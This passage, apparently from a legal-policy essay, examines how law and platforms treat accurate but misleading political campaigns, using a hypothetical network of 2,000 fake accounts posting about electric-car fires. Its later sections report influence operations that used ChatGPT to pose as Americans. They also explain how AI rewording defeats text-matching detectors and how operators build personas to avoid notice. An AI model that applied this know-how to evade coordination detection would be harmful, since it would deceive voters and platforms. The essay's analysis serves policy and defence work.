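Defenders of the Act reply that it regulates platforms' systems, not individual statements. Platforms must assess a wide range of risks but don't have to respond to all of them in the same way. Parliaments decide which content is illegal, and the Act does not let the Commission add to the list. On this view, the Commission can press a platform to suppress illegal posts, but for lawful ones it can demand only measures that do not depend on what a post says. Examples include slowing the spread of all rapidly shared posts and giving users more control over their feeds.

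The defenders have the better reading of the Act, and the final decisions so far against X and TikTok fit it. But the limit the defenders describe is not explicit in the text, and the Commission goes beyond it in its election guidelines by recommending that platforms demote lawful disinformation. The critics are also right that a threatening letter can affect speech long before a court can rule on it.

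The limit is especially important for accurate posts. Outsiders can check whether a suppressed claim was false, but when a platform suppresses a true claim, they have to rely on the platform's opinion of which other facts mattered. One useful test of a measure is whether the Commission would also demand it against a campaign that posted only about the 300 petrol-car fires. A limit on repeated posts would pass, but a request to reduce "hostility to electric cars" would not.

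## Free-speech limits on punishing misleading speech

A parliament could extend the consumer-law test to public debate by banning any post, accurate or not, that is likely to mislead the average voter and change their vote. The ban might cover the 2,000 accounts posting about 12 electric-car fires, but it would also cover many newspaper columns and campaign leaflets. Courts in Europe and the United States would probably reject it, and countries with similar laws have had discouraging results.

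### Article 10 of the European Convention

Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects the freedom to hold opinions and to receive and share information. A government that restricts this freedom must meet three conditions:

1. The restriction must be "prescribed by law", and the law must be clear enough for people to foresee what it forbids.
2. It must pursue an aim that Article 10 lists, such as public safety, health or the rights of others.
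3. It must be "necessary in a democratic society", which means that it answers a pressing social need and is proportionate.

The imagined ban would meet the second condition, because fair elections protect the rights of others. It would have trouble meeting the first, because campaigners can't easily foresee which omitted facts a judge will consider important to a vote. The third is probably the hardest to meet, because the European Court of Human Rights allows few restrictions on political speech, and a government worried about the campaign could publish both fire rates instead.

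The main ruling on false election news is the European Court of Human Rights' *Salov v. Ukraine* (2005). Just before Ukraine's 1999 presidential election, a lawyer representing one of the candidates handed out copies of a forged newspaper reporting that the sitting president, Leonid Kuchma, had died. A Ukrainian court gave the lawyer a suspended five-year prison sentence. The European Court held that this violated Article 10, partly because the Ukrainian courts had not shown that he meant to mislead voters and because he had only eight copies. It added that Article 10 does not stop people from discussing or passing on information they strongly suspect is untrue.

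The car-fire campaign is deliberate and far larger than the conduct in *Salov*, which would count against it. But its reports are true, and the court in *Salov* did not decide whether a state may punish people for spreading true reports in order to mislead.

*Hertel v. Switzerland* (1998) is closer to the imagined ban, because it involved a business law applied to a public debate. Swiss unfair-competition law covers misleading as well as inaccurate statements about other people's products. Hans Ulrich Hertel had co-written a small study suggesting that microwaved food was harmful, and a magazine published extracts with a picture of the Grim Reaper. An association of appliance makers obtained an order that stopped Hertel from saying such food was dangerous. The European Court held that the order violated Article 10. States have more freedom to restrict purely commercial statements than contributions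 to a debate about public health.

The Swiss courts then replaced the order with a narrower one, which barred Hertel from telling the public that the danger was scientifically proven unless he mentioned that scientists disagreed. In 2002, the European Court rejected his complaint about the narrower order. So a duty to add context may be compatible with Article 10 even where a ban is not.

Good faith also matters. In another Ukrainian case, a broadcaster had reported that an officer intentionally jumped out of a trolleybus. The European Audiovisual Observatory reports that the Court agreed with national judges that the broadcaster had failed to verify this, and repeated that Article 10 protects journalists on condition that they act in good faith to provide accurate and reliable information. An operator who deliberately hides the petrol-car figures would struggle to claim good faith, so Article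 10 probably leaves room for a narrow rule against deliberate paltering in politics.

### The First Amendment

American law leaves less room to punish misleading speech. Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board, falsely told a public meeting that he had received the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down the law that made this lie a crime. As The Future of Free Speech explains, the Court found no general First Amendment exception for false statements, and Justice Kennedy wrote that the remedy for false speech is true speech.

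Kennedy spoke for only four of the six justices in the majority. The other two would have accepted a narrower law against lies that cause specific harm, but warned that officials could use a broad one selectively against speakers they disliked. In 2013, Congress passed a narrower version that applies only to people who lie about medals to obtain money or another tangible benefit.

Lower courts have applied similar reasoning to elections. In 2010, an anti-abortion group planned a billboard accusing an Ohio congressman of voting for taxpayer-funded abortion, because he had voted for President Obama's health-care law. Ohio prohibited knowingly false campaign statements, and a panel of its elections commission found probable cause, by a 2–1 vote, that the group had broken the law. A federal appeals court struck down the law in 2016. If the First Amendment protects even some deliberate lies about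 candidates, it is hard to see how a state could punish accurate reports of car fires.

Advertising has weaker protection. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court set out a four-part test for restrictions on commercial speech. The First Amendment protects such speech only if it concerns a lawful activity and is not misleading. The government may still restrict protected commercial speech, but only to serve a substantial interest, in a way that directly advances that interest and goes no further than necessary.

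The first part of the test lets American regulators act against a dealer whose accurate answer misleads a buyer. The campaign's posts don't propose a sale, so they get the full protection of political speech.

One narrow exception applies to elections. In *Minnesota Voters Alliance v. Mansky* (2018), the Supreme Court did not doubt that states may prohibit "messages intended to mislead voters about voting requirements and procedures". Such a law could cover a true but incomplete post, such as one that gives a polling station's hours but omits that a particular group of voters cannot use it. It would not cover posts on unrelated subjects, such as car fires.

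### Rulings on AI-made election content

Several American states have passed laws against deceptive AI-made content in elections. California's 2024 law covered realistic fake images, video and audio that were likely to harm a candidate's electoral prospects or undermine confidence in an election. Christopher Kohls, who had made a parody advertisement with an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice, challenged the law in court.

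A federal judge blocked most of the law in October 2024 and struck it down in August 2025. The law applied to content that was only likely to cause harm, and the judge thought that replying to such content would restrict speech less than banning it. The law exempted labelled parody, but the required label would have filled Kohls's whole screen. The judge also struck down a related law on platforms, because a federal statute protects them from liability for what users post.

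Kohls and a state legislator also challenged Minnesota's law, but in 2025 an appeals court refused to block it because Kohls's labelled parodies did not fall under the law and the legislator had waited too long to sue. The decision did not settle whether the law is constitutional.

Both states were regulating media that falsely appears genuine. That problem is narrower and easier to check than a misleading selection of facts. A court that rejected California's law would almost certainly reject one that punished accurate posts for what they left out.

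### Singapore's orders

Singapore's 2019 Protection from Online Falsehoods and Manipulation Act counts even partly misleading statements as false and lets a minister order the speaker to publish a correction. CIMA, an American organisation that supports independent media abroad, points out that a court considers whether the statement was false only after the minister has decided.

An order from December 2019 shows how the law can apply to a misleading comparison. Lim Tean, the leader of a small opposition party, had posted on Facebook that the government spent 167 million Singapore dollars a year on grants and bursaries for citizens and 238 million on foreign students. The government replied that the smaller figure covered only bursaries in tertiary education. The education ministry's whole budget was about 13 billion dollars, almost all of it spent on citizens.

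On these figures, the comparison was badly misleading, much like the dealer's answer about the 12 fires. The correction also left the original posts online, so readers could see both sides. A similar order against the car-fire campaign would add both fire rates to every post.

The choice of targets is more worrying. The first order under the law went to another opposition politician, who had questioned the governance of Singapore's sovereign wealth funds. The next two cases involved a dissident website and an opposition party, and Lim's was the fourth. Even if all four orders were justified on the facts, ministers could leave equally misleading statements by their own supporters uncorrected.

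### France's narrower law

France's 2018 law on information manipulation applies during the three months before a national vote. A judge can order a stop to "inaccurate or misleading" claims of fact that could distort the vote if they are being spread online deliberately, on a massive scale and by artificial or automated means. The judge must decide within 48 hours. At first sight, the law closely fits the car-fire campaign.

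But the Constitutional Council, which reviewed the law before it took effect, interpreted it to cover only claims that can objectively be shown to be false, and to exclude opinions, partial inaccuracies and simple exaggerations. This interpretation largely restores the falsity requirement that the words "or misleading" seemed to remove.

In the first case, in 2019, two politicians objected to the interior minister's tweet that protesters had attacked a Paris hospital. Protesters had entered the hospital grounds, but the evidence did not support the word "attacked". The court refused to act because the claim had some connection with real events. Every post about the 12 fires is much more closely connected to real events.

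### Ghana's partial-truth rule

Ghana's government published a misinformation bill in 2025 that covers partial truths. Its text, in Apdigh's *Misinformation, Disinformation, Hate Speech and Publication of Other Information (MDHI) Bill, 2025*, treats a partial disclosure of the truth as false if the omission makes the whole statement "more misleading than true". But the neighbouring subsection counts information as false only if verified facts can disprove it. Verified facts can't disprove a true report that 12 electric cars caught fire, so a court would have to decide whether disproving its misleading implication is enough.

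Like the EU's 2018 code on disinformation, the bill exempts "clearly identified partisan news", which it defines to include information "biased in its framing". The exemption is sensible because readers can allow for bias when they know who is speaking.

Other parts of the bill are drafted much less carefully. It allows liability only when liability serves the public interest, but that includes preventing a loss of confidence in public institutions. The Media Foundation for West Africa objects that people accused over statements about elections or public health would have to prove the statements true, and that a body under ministerial direction would enforce the law. It wants the government to redraft the whole bill.

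The bill does not seem to have become law by early December 2026. In November 2025, allAfrica's *Ghana* (2025) reported that President Mahama had said the bill was before Parliament and was not designed to restrict free expression. However, the latest step listed in Digital Policy Alert's legislative tracker, *Ghana*, is from 31 October 2025, when the government began processing consultation responses.

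Ghana's law shows that a falsity requirement does not protect speakers from harsh punishment. The current offence covers alarming statements that the speaker knows, or has reason to believe, are false, according to ARTICLE 19's *Ghana* (2021). In July 2026, a court sentenced a TikTok user to a year in prison with hard labour over videos about the president, including an unsupported claim that he had sacrificed 32 cows in a ritual. allAfrica's *Ghana* (2026) reports that opposition members of parliament then called for the repeal of this offence and a related one on offensive conduct.

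### Misinformation laws worldwide

Laws against misinformation have spread quickly. Chesterman (2025) found in *Lawful but Awful* that 37 of the 193 UN members had such a law in 2016 and 102 did in 2023, while the number of laws rose from 45 to 151. Less free and poorer countries tended to pass them first, but growth is now steepest in Western countries. CIMA counted 105 laws in 78 countries between 2011 and 2022. The totals differ because the two studies cover different periods and kinds of law.

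The penalties are often severe. Bradshaw, Lim and Haque (2025), in *The Global Spread of Misinformation Laws*, sorted legal provisions by penalty and by the type of government that passed them:

| Type of government | Jail sentences | Fines | Removal or forced correction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Closed autocracy | 16 | 16 | 10 |
| Electoral autocracy | 29 | 32 | 18 |
| Electoral democracy | 16 | 16 | 3 |
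| Liberal democracy | 5 | 2 | 1 |

Autocracies account for 45 of the 66 jail provisions, and their penalties often target journalists and ordinary users. In liberal democracies and some other Western countries, penalties apply to social media executives, or to people who knowingly interfere in democratic processes for a foreign government.

CIMA reports that 39 of the almost 400 journalists in prison worldwide in 2022 were there on misinformation charges. Its totals for such cases are 22 for 2011–2015 and 225 for 2016–2022. These figures come from the Committee to Protect Journalists' annual census of imprisoned journalists, so they probably count some people more than once, but the rise is still too large to dismiss. A review of legislation in 31 countries, described by Nieman Lab, found that misinformation laws do little to protect journalists' freedom and can put them at greater risk.

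These counts show that many governments already abuse the power to punish false statements, which is a good reason to hesitate before letting them also punish accurate but misleading ones. The counts can't show that this wider power makes abuse more common, because none of them separates laws that cover accurate but misleading statements from laws that require falsity.

### The case against a general ban

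Journalists and advocates have to select facts. A reporter who describes one car fire in 300 words leaves out nearly everything known about car safety, and a defence lawyer is supposed to present one side. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the US Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from candidates they had criticised. The Court held that editors decide how to treat public issues, "whether fair or unfair". A law that required a local newspaper to add petrol-car figures to every report of an electric-car fire would also interfere with that decision.

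People also disagree about what misleads. Jones and colleagues' two labellers often disagreed about transcripts of conversations on factual questions with known answers. Ohio's panel split over a billboard about one vote in Congress. Disagreement would probably be worse in a dispute about car restrictions, because officials who support them are more likely to think the missing petrol-car figures matter. Campaigners who could not predict the outcome might avoid the subject.

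A more careful definition would help only a little. Ó Fathaigh, Helberger and Appelman (2021), in *The perils of legally defining disinformation*, examine three influential European definitions of disinformation, two of which include misleading information, and conclude that all three are too broad and imprecise to use as legal categories. Requiring an intention to mislead would exclude honest partisans, but *Truth, intention and harm* warns that intention is difficult to prove and evidence of it is often unavailable.

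These are strong reasons to reject the hypothetical ban, but weaker reasons to reject rules for particular situations, some of which have penalized accurate statements for decades.

### Defamation by implication

In *Memphis Publishing v. Nichols* (1978), a newspaper had reported that a woman found her husband with Mrs Nichols at the Nichols home and shot Mrs Nichols. Each statement was accurate, but the report implied that Mrs Nichols was having an affair with the man. It left out that Mr Nichols and two neighbours were also there, and that they were all sitting in the living room talking. The Tennessee Supreme Court held that the literal truth of the statements was no defence if their overall meaning was false and defamatory.

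An unflattering selection of facts is defamatory only if it concerns an identifiable person and reasonably implies something false about them. Some American courts also require signs in the text that the writer intended or endorsed the implication. Public figures must usually prove that the publisher knew the implication was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was true.

These limits address many of the objections to a general ban. Mrs Nichols could identify the false implication in one sentence, and adding one omitted fact would have corrected it. She also decided whether to sue, so a government could not use the rule to choose which newspapers to punish.

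### Half-truths told to investors

American securities law similarly bars companies from omitting a material fact when the omission makes their other statements misleading. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court considered whether this rule also covers silence.

A Macquarie subsidiary stored heavy fuel oil. An international rule that would soon cap the sulphur content of most ships' fuel at 0.5 percent threatened demand for that oil, but Macquarie had not discussed the rule in its reports to investors. When the company later announced a fall in storage business, its share price dropped by about 41 percent. The Court held unanimously that investors cannot sue under this provision over a pure omission, even if other regulations required the company to disclose the fact. They must show that the omission made something the company said a half-truth. Justice Sotomayor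 illustrated the difference with a child who eats a whole cake, where telling his parents nothing is a pure omission and telling them "I had dessert" is a half-truth.

This rule is workable partly because investors are all trying to judge what a security is worth, which gives courts a fairly stable way to decide which facts are material. It also helps that an investor who sues must prove that the company acted knowingly or recklessly, and that the investor relied on the statement and lost money.

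American courts do not read this wider rule into laws that mention only falsity. Patrick Thompson took out three bank loans totalling $219,000 and later said he had borrowed $110,000, the amount of the first loan. In *Thompson v. United States* (2025), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a criminal ban on "false" statements to influence a federal agency did not cover statements that were misleading but true. One example was a doctor who says "I've done a hundred of these surgeries" when 99 of the patients died.

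The Court noted that many other statutes explicitly cover misleading statements, so legislators can include half-truths if they want to. It also agreed that context can make a statement false. Thompson's invoice showed a balance of $269,000, and he conceded that his words would have been false if someone had asked, "did you borrow $269,000?" The dealer's assistant's answer to a question about comparative risk can be false in the same way.

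### Which limits could the campaign meet?

A law against the political campaign would need limits of its own. Those in existing rules mostly don't fit:

| Existing rule | What limits it | Would it cover the campaign? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defamation by implication | An identifiable victim and a false implication about them | Only if the posts pointed to a particular person or company |
| Securities half-truths | A misleading statement connected with buying or selling securities | No |
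| Fraud | A false representation made to obtain money or another benefit | Only if it deceived people to obtain something, such as donations |
| Rules on voting procedures | Misleading information about how to vote | No |

The posts would come closest to defamation if all 12 fires involved one manufacturer's cars. The manufacturer could argue that the posts implied its cars were unusually dangerous, and the fire rates would help a court check whether they were. But a court can't protect the reputation of electric cars in general, and voters are not the people being defamed. The campaign also has no duty to voters like the one a company has to investors when it makes a statement about its business.

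The most promising limit is to punish only speech that implies a specific false claim. Many readers of the posts would conclude that electric cars catch fire more often than petrol cars, which the fire rates show is false. If a voter asked which type burns more often, an account that mentioned only the 12 fires would imply much the same claim as the dealer. But most of the posts are not answers, and a court would have to infer the claim from thousands of separate reports. In the United States, *Alvarez* would still be an obstacle, because a false claim about cars in general usually causes none of the specific harms that allow the government to punish a lie. In Europe, Hertel's second case suggests that a duty to add the fire rates would have a better chance of being upheld than a fine.

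The campaign also implies that 2,000 separate people are posting, which is easier to prove false. Anyone with the account records could check this without deciding which facts about fires matter to the vote. A rule against faking the number of people posting would still have to protect people who post anonymously or organise openly for a cause.

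## Rules on coordination, disguise and hidden sponsorship

Platforms already have rules against networks of fake accounts, and several governments have passed laws about who is speaking and who is paying. These rules can cover the 2,000 accounts posting about electric-car fires because the accounts hide who runs them. Most of the rules can't cover a campaign group that posts the same 12 reports under its own name.

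### Meta's rule on coordinated inauthentic behaviour

Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior* prohibits using networks of fake accounts, Pages or Groups to deceive people about who runs them or where they come from. Coordinated inauthentic behaviour is the more serious form, in which false identities are central and the operators use "adversarial methods" to avoid detection or seem authentic. The rule applies whatever the network posts. If a network posted reports of car fires, Meta would have to establish that the same people control the accounts and that the identities are false, but it would not have to check the reports.

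An earlier version of the rule also prohibited deceiving users about how popular something is. The current version doesn't list popularity, although the equivalent rule for advertisers, Meta's *Inauthentic behavior*, still does. The change probably makes little difference to the car-fire campaign, because anyone who uses an account to pose as a worried voter is already deceiving users about their identity.

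### The EU's definition of foreign manipulation

The European External Action Service (EEAS), the EU's diplomatic service, also moved away from judging content. Its *Foreign Information Manipulation and Interference* (2021) proposed using the term in its title instead of "disinformation" for the activities of foreign actors. It defines these activities as a "mostly non-illegal pattern of behaviour" that threatens or could harm values, procedures and political processes. The behaviour must be manipulative, intentional and coordinated.

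The EEAS lists fake accounts, fake websites, forged letters and harassment as kinds of manipulation, alongside spreading false or misleading information. A government that promotes a true story through fake accounts can therefore meet the definition. Intent is hard to prove directly, so the EEAS infers it from the repeated use of several such techniques together.

The EEAS uses the definition mainly to decide what to monitor and expose, and it is not a law. EUISS, the EU's security think tank, argues for extending the analysis to activities that may not be explicitly intentional or coordinated. That could help researchers understand how a story spreads, but it would be a bad basis for penalties, because intent and coordination distinguish an operation from many people sharing the same news.

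### Recent operations that used accurate material

Covert operators already promote real news. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes two networks run by ANO Dialog, an organisation founded by Moscow's city government. One promoted real Reuters and Politico articles about Russian presidential representative Kirill Dmitriev to Americans while surveying them on whether they viewed him positively. The other repeatedly boosted real news stories that suited its aims before Armenia's June 2026 election.

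OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank that people in Russia promoted with posts written by ChatGPT. OpenAI sampled 36 articles on the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some of them under the wrong author's name. The real scholarship lent credibility to the institute's "sovereignty index", which presented Russia favorably.

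OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes the closest match to the car-fire campaign. Operators in China used ChatGPT to write comments in which they posed as Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity prices. They posted the comments on X with links to legitimate news stories about power prices. OpenAI does not call the price claims false, and many Americans sincerely make them. OpenAI depends on data centres, so it is not a neutral judge of their critics, but the operators' disguise is a separate issue from whether data centres raise prices.

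| Operation | Accurate or genuine material | Assets Meta removed | Known audience |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ANO Dialog, Armenia | Real news articles | 25 Facebook accounts, 13 Pages, 13 Instagram accounts | About 9,600 Page followers and 10,400 Instagram followers |
| ANO Dialog, United States, Moldova and elsewhere | Reuters and Politico articles | 69 Facebook accounts, 58 Pages, 3 Groups, 14 Instagram accounts | About 8,000 Page followers and 900 Instagram followers |
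| International Burke Institute | Copied academic articles | 7 Facebook accounts, 9 Pages, 8 Instagram accounts | About 200 followers each for Pages and Instagram; linked Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 each |
| Data-centre posts | Links to legitimate news | None reported | No account total published; no meaningful spread found |

These audiences are small, and some of the followers may be fake. EEAS (2026) counted 540 incidents in 2025, involving 10,500 channels. AI played a part in 147 of the incidents (27 percent), up from 41 the year before, but much of the AI material was poor and drew little genuine engagement. Reach also seems to depend more on which account posts a text than on who wrote it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) notes that some AI-written posts got tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch got almost none, probably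 because some of the accounts were much more popular.

These figures cover only detected operations, and more careful ones could have gone unnoticed. Nobody measured what share of the content was accurate or how many people changed their minds.

### The EU regulation on political advertising

EU Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since October 2025. It covers messages designed to influence an election, a referendum or legislation, whether or not they are accurate. Each political advertisement must carry a label naming the sponsor and whoever ultimately controls it, and a linked notice must give the amount spent and its source. In the three months before a vote, advertising firms may not work for most sponsors from outside the EU.

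If a petrol-car manufacturer secretly paid an agency to run the 2,000 accounts, the agency would probably have to label the posts and name the manufacturer. Voters would then learn who was behind the campaign.

The labelling duties fall mainly on businesses that provide advertising services. Facebook does not provide such a service when it hosts an ordinary free post, so a campaign that used its own staff and free accounts might avoid most of the duties. The regulation also exempts opinions that people express in a personal capacity. Real voters need that exemption, but a campaign could use fake accounts to present its messages as personal opinions.

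Google and Meta stopped accepting political advertisements in the EU in autumn 2025, saying the regulation was unworkable. As a result, an honest campaign group can no longer pay Facebook to show voters its labelled advertisement, but an operator using 2,000 fake accounts is unaffected.

### Bot-disclosure laws

California passed the best-known American law on bots in 2018. It prohibits using a bot to communicate with someone in California online in order to sell them something or influence their vote, if the operator intends to mislead them about the bot's artificial identity. Operators are not liable if they clearly disclose that they are using a bot.

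The law is weaker here because it applies only if the operator hides the bot's identity for the purpose of knowingly deceiving the person "about the content of the communication". The campaign's operator could argue that the content was accurate reports of 12 real fires, so nobody was deceived about it. A prosecutor could answer that "content" includes the implied claim that electric cars burn more often. The operator's reading seems at least as natural, so a law about disguise may contain something close to a falsity requirement.

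The law also defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the actions or posts are not the result of a person. An operator who paid staff to approve each post could argue that their accounts are not bots. Even if the operator complied fully, readers would learn only that each account was automated, not that the same operator ran all 2,000.

### The UK's foreign interference offence

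The statute that comes closest to the subject of accurate but misleading speech is British. Under the *National Security Act 2023* (2023), foreign interference carries up to 14 years in prison. In the version of the offence that matters here, a prosecutor must prove three things:

1. The person made a misrepresentation.
2. The conduct had a link to a foreign power.
3. The person intended an "interference effect", such as interfering with how people take part in an election or referendum, or was reckless about causing one.

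Section 15 defines a misrepresentation as something a reasonable person would consider "false or misleading" in a way that matters to the interference effect. The speaker must know or intend that it is false or misleading. A misrepresentation can be express or implied, and it can concern the speaker's identity or purpose. It can also be a misleading presentation of information, "even if some or all of the information is true".

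Suppose the vote on petrol cars is a British referendum and an oil-exporting government pays for the 2,000 accounts. The false identities are misrepresentations, so a prosecution could succeed without mentioning fire statistics. Prosecutors could also argue that posting only about the 12 electric-car fires misrepresents the risk. Under section 15, a misrepresentation can be made by any kind of conduct, so a court could consider the campaign as a whole rather than one post at a time.

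The Act's rules on registering foreign influence define misrepresentation in nearly the same way as section 15, but add that it can be made by omission. The defence could argue that Parliament deliberately left omissions out of section 15. This argument is probably weak for a campaign that posts about some fires and hides others, since selective posting is a way of presenting information, but it might protect someone who simply said nothing.

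The offence is broad in other ways. In the speech *The Foreign Hand and Foreign Interference* (2024), the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, a lawyer who reviews these powers for the government, points out that the interference need not be severe or change a result. Intending to benefit a foreign power can be enough to establish a link to it, even if that government knows nothing about it. Someone who campaigns in Britain for more arms for Ukraine could meet that condition.

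Such a campaigner then differs from a criminal only in being open and honest, a difference the reviewer calls potentially "wafer-thin". Supporting an argument with partial statistics could count as a misrepresentation, and so could using sock puppets (accounts under invented identities). The requirement of knowledge or intention protects people who sincerely think electric cars are more dangerous. It gives less protection to an ordinary campaigner who knowingly leaves out an inconvenient figure, as campaigners often do.

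A domestic operator who ran the same 2,000 accounts for a domestic purpose would fall outside the offence, even though the accounts would mislead British voters just as much. A reasonable argument for treating foreign governments differently is that they have a weaker claim to take part in another country's vote.

### Romania's annulled election

Romania acted on evidence of disguise after people had voted. On 24 November 2024, Călin Georgescu, a nationalist who had polled in single digits and reported spending nothing, came first in the opening round of the presidential election with about 23 percent of the vote. The Constitutional Court confirmed the result on 2 December. Four days later, when Romanians abroad were already voting in the second round, the court annulled the whole election.

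In between, the president had published declassified notes from the security services. The notes described about 25,000 TikTok accounts that became very active shortly before the vote, and a TikTok user who had paid $381,000 to people promoting Georgescu. They also described influencers who accepted money to list the qualities of an ideal president without naming anyone, while commenters supplied Georgescu's name. A fact-checker would have found almost nothing to correct in those videos.

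The Court relied on undeclared campaign funding and on the non-transparent use of digital technology and AI, which it found had distorted voters' choice and candidates' equal chances. It did not need to find that particular posts were false. But it acted on its own initiative and cited the notes without testing their evidence in a hearing.

The published notes compared the campaign to Russian operations elsewhere without proving that Russia directed it. Then the Romanian news site Snoop reported that the National Liberal Party, which was in government, had paid for the influencer campaign about an ideal president. The party said that someone had diverted the campaign to benefit Georgescu. If so, at least part of what looked like foreign interference had a domestic sponsor.

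The Venice Commission, which advises the Council of Europe on constitutional law, responded in January 2025 with general standards for annulling elections. It advised courts to annul elections only in exceptional circumstances, to identify the violations and evidence precisely, and not to rely solely on classified intelligence. It also warned that the effect of an online campaign on an election result is hard to prove.

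That last problem would be just as serious for the car-fire campaign. Evidence of coordination that justifies removing 2,000 accounts may be far too weak to justify annulling a vote. A platform can restore accounts it removed by mistake, but a court that wrongly annuls a vote has overruled millions of people. Romania held a new election in May 2025 without Georgescu, whom the authorities had barred from standing, and Nicușor Dan won.

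### Who could still post about the 12 fires?

The same accurate posts get very different treatment depending on who publishes them:

| Who posts | Meta's rule | EU advertising regulation | UK offence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A hidden operator with 2,000 fake accounts | Prohibited | Labels probably required if an outside agency runs them | Only with a link to a foreign power |
| A campaign group under its own name | Allowed | Allowed, with labels on paid advertising | Only with a link to a foreign power and a misleading presentation |
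| 2,000 real people whom a sponsor secretly pays | Probably allowed if they use their own accounts | Labels probably required | Only with a link to a foreign power |
| 2,000 unpaid volunteers posting a group's AI drafts | Probably allowed | Probably exempt as personal opinion | Only with a link to a foreign power and a misrepresentation |
| One anonymous voter | Allowed | Exempt as personal opinion | Only with a link to a foreign power and a misrepresentation |

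The openly named group in the second row could leave many voters with the same wrong idea about electric cars. Of the three rules, only the UK offence might treat the group's choice of facts as wrongful, and only if a foreign power is involved.

The volunteers in the fourth row are the hardest case. *IO Factory* (2026) uses the term "cyborg propaganda" for human accounts that post centrally shaped AI content. Each volunteer is a real person who may agree with every word, like someone who signs a letter that a charity drafted. When 2,000 volunteers publish differently worded posts, a reader may still overestimate how many people thought of the subject independently. But a ban would cover a great deal of ordinary campaigning.

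### How platforms find coordination

The simplest method is to look for repeated text. One basic measure divides the number of different words that two posts share by the number of different words in the two posts combined. Take these three posts:

- "An electric car caught fire in a garage on Monday"
- "An electric car caught fire in a garage last Monday"
- "Firefighters spent Monday tackling a blaze inside somebody's parked EV"

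The first two versions share 9 of 11 words, for a score of 0.82. The first and third share only 2 of 18 words, "a" and "Monday", for a score of 0.11. A language model can produce thousands of versions like the third, which would defeat this check. Such rewording would also weaken rules such as Meta's *Inauthentic sharing*, under which Meta reduces the reach of accounts that share "the same content" at high rates in a coordinated way.

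Software that compares meanings would match all three posts, but it would also match the posts of thousands of real people discussing the same fire.

Investigators therefore look at how accounts behave. Galli and Contissa list sharing patterns and the timing of posts among the useful signals (in *Disinformazione digitale*, edited by Califano, Fabrizzi and Sartor, 2026). Meta traced one scam network partly because a few devices were connected to a very large number of accounts. Every covert influence network in Meta's latest report used AI in some form. One, run from Israel, had 1,044 Instagram accounts and used AI to write comments suited to each post. Meta still found these networks through their behaviour, technical traces and connections between accounts, and it considers these methods effective against AI for now.

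The car-fire campaign would leave a pattern of this kind however well it varied its wording, because all 2,000 accounts post about the same 12 fires. The operator could hide the pattern by having each account cover only three fires, but would then need 8,000 accounts to publish the same 24,000 posts, with more devices, phone numbers and histories to fake. AI agents can reduce this work by giving each account its own interests and daily routine. According to OpenAI, internal reports by the operators behind the data-centre posts already discussed building believable everyday personas and keeping accounts' activity separate so that Facebook would not notice the coordination.

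### Mistakes and anonymous speakers

Real movements can look coordinated too. Members of a residents' group may join Facebook in the same week, share the same article within an hour and post from one community centre's internet connection. In *Inauthentic Behavior Report*, Meta's former head of security policy, Gleicher (2020), acknowledged grey areas between acceptable and deceptive behaviour.

Even a very accurate detector would wrongly flag many real people, because they greatly outnumber fake accounts. Suppose that 500,000 real people post about the vote and the detector finds 90 percent of the 2,000 fake accounts, which is 1,800. If it also flags one real person in a thousand, 500 real people are flagged, and they make up 22 percent of all flagged accounts. If it flags one in a hundred, the number rises to 5,000, or almost three quarters of all flagged accounts. A platform should therefore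 have evidence of common control, such as shared devices or payments, before it removes anyone.

The law has to protect people who hide their names for good reasons. In 1988, Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets in Ohio against a proposed school tax. Some were signed only "Concerned Parents and Tax Payers". Ohio fined her 100 dollars under a law against anonymous campaign literature. In *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995), the US Supreme Court struck down that law 7–2, holding that the First Amendment protects anonymous political leaflets. The Court reasoned that Ohio could pursue fraud directly without banning all anonymous campaign literature.

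McIntyre's signature suggested several authors when there was only one, which is a very mild version of the false impression the 2,000 accounts create. Any law against faking numbers would need to avoid covering cases like hers. It could apply only to someone who knowingly runs a large number of accounts as if they belonged to separate people. It could also let operators stay anonymous but require a label such as "one of 2,000 accounts run by the same operator", which would correct the false impression of numbers.

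American courts have been more willing to accept rules that require sponsors of paid advertising to identify themselves. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court upheld such rules 8–1 while striking down limits on corporate election spending. A law against hidden funding would therefore be easier to defend in the United States than one requiring every political account to name its owner.

### Does disclosure make messages less persuasive?

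Telling people that an AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how persuasive it is. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies. Some participants were told that an expert AI model wrote the message, others that a human policy expert did, and the rest saw no label. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels did not significantly change how persuasive the messages were. So voters could learn from the AI Act's labels that AI wrote the car-fire posts and still be influenced almost as much.

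The evidence for naming the sponsor is more promising. *Sponsorship, Disclosure, and Donors* (Ridout, Franz and Fowler, 2015) found that the same American political advertisement was more persuasive when it came from an unfamiliar outside group than from a candidate, and that information about the group's donors reduced this advantage. A voter who learns that a petrol-car manufacturer paid for a post has a specific reason to wonder what the post leaves out, which a "Written by AI" label does not provide.

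The effect of disclosing a sponsor probably depends on whether people notice the disclosure and recognise the name. "Sponsored by Citizens for Road Safety" might even make a post more convincing, so the EU regulation's requirement to name whoever controls the sponsor is useful.

Neither experiment tested the most important disclosure here, that one operator runs the 2,000 accounts that appear to belong to strangers. This disclosure would give readers who had taken the accounts' agreement as evidence good reason to discount it. It might not change the minds of readers who were moved by the fires themselves, because they would still not know the fire rates.

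## Duties on those who build and deploy AI systems

Governments could put duties on the companies that make or use AI systems rather than on people who post or publish. Consumer law already does this to some extent, but it applies only when somebody is selling something, and usually after a buyer has been misled. New duties on these companies could apply before anyone uses a system and cover advice that has nothing to do with a sale.

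### Advice and advocacy

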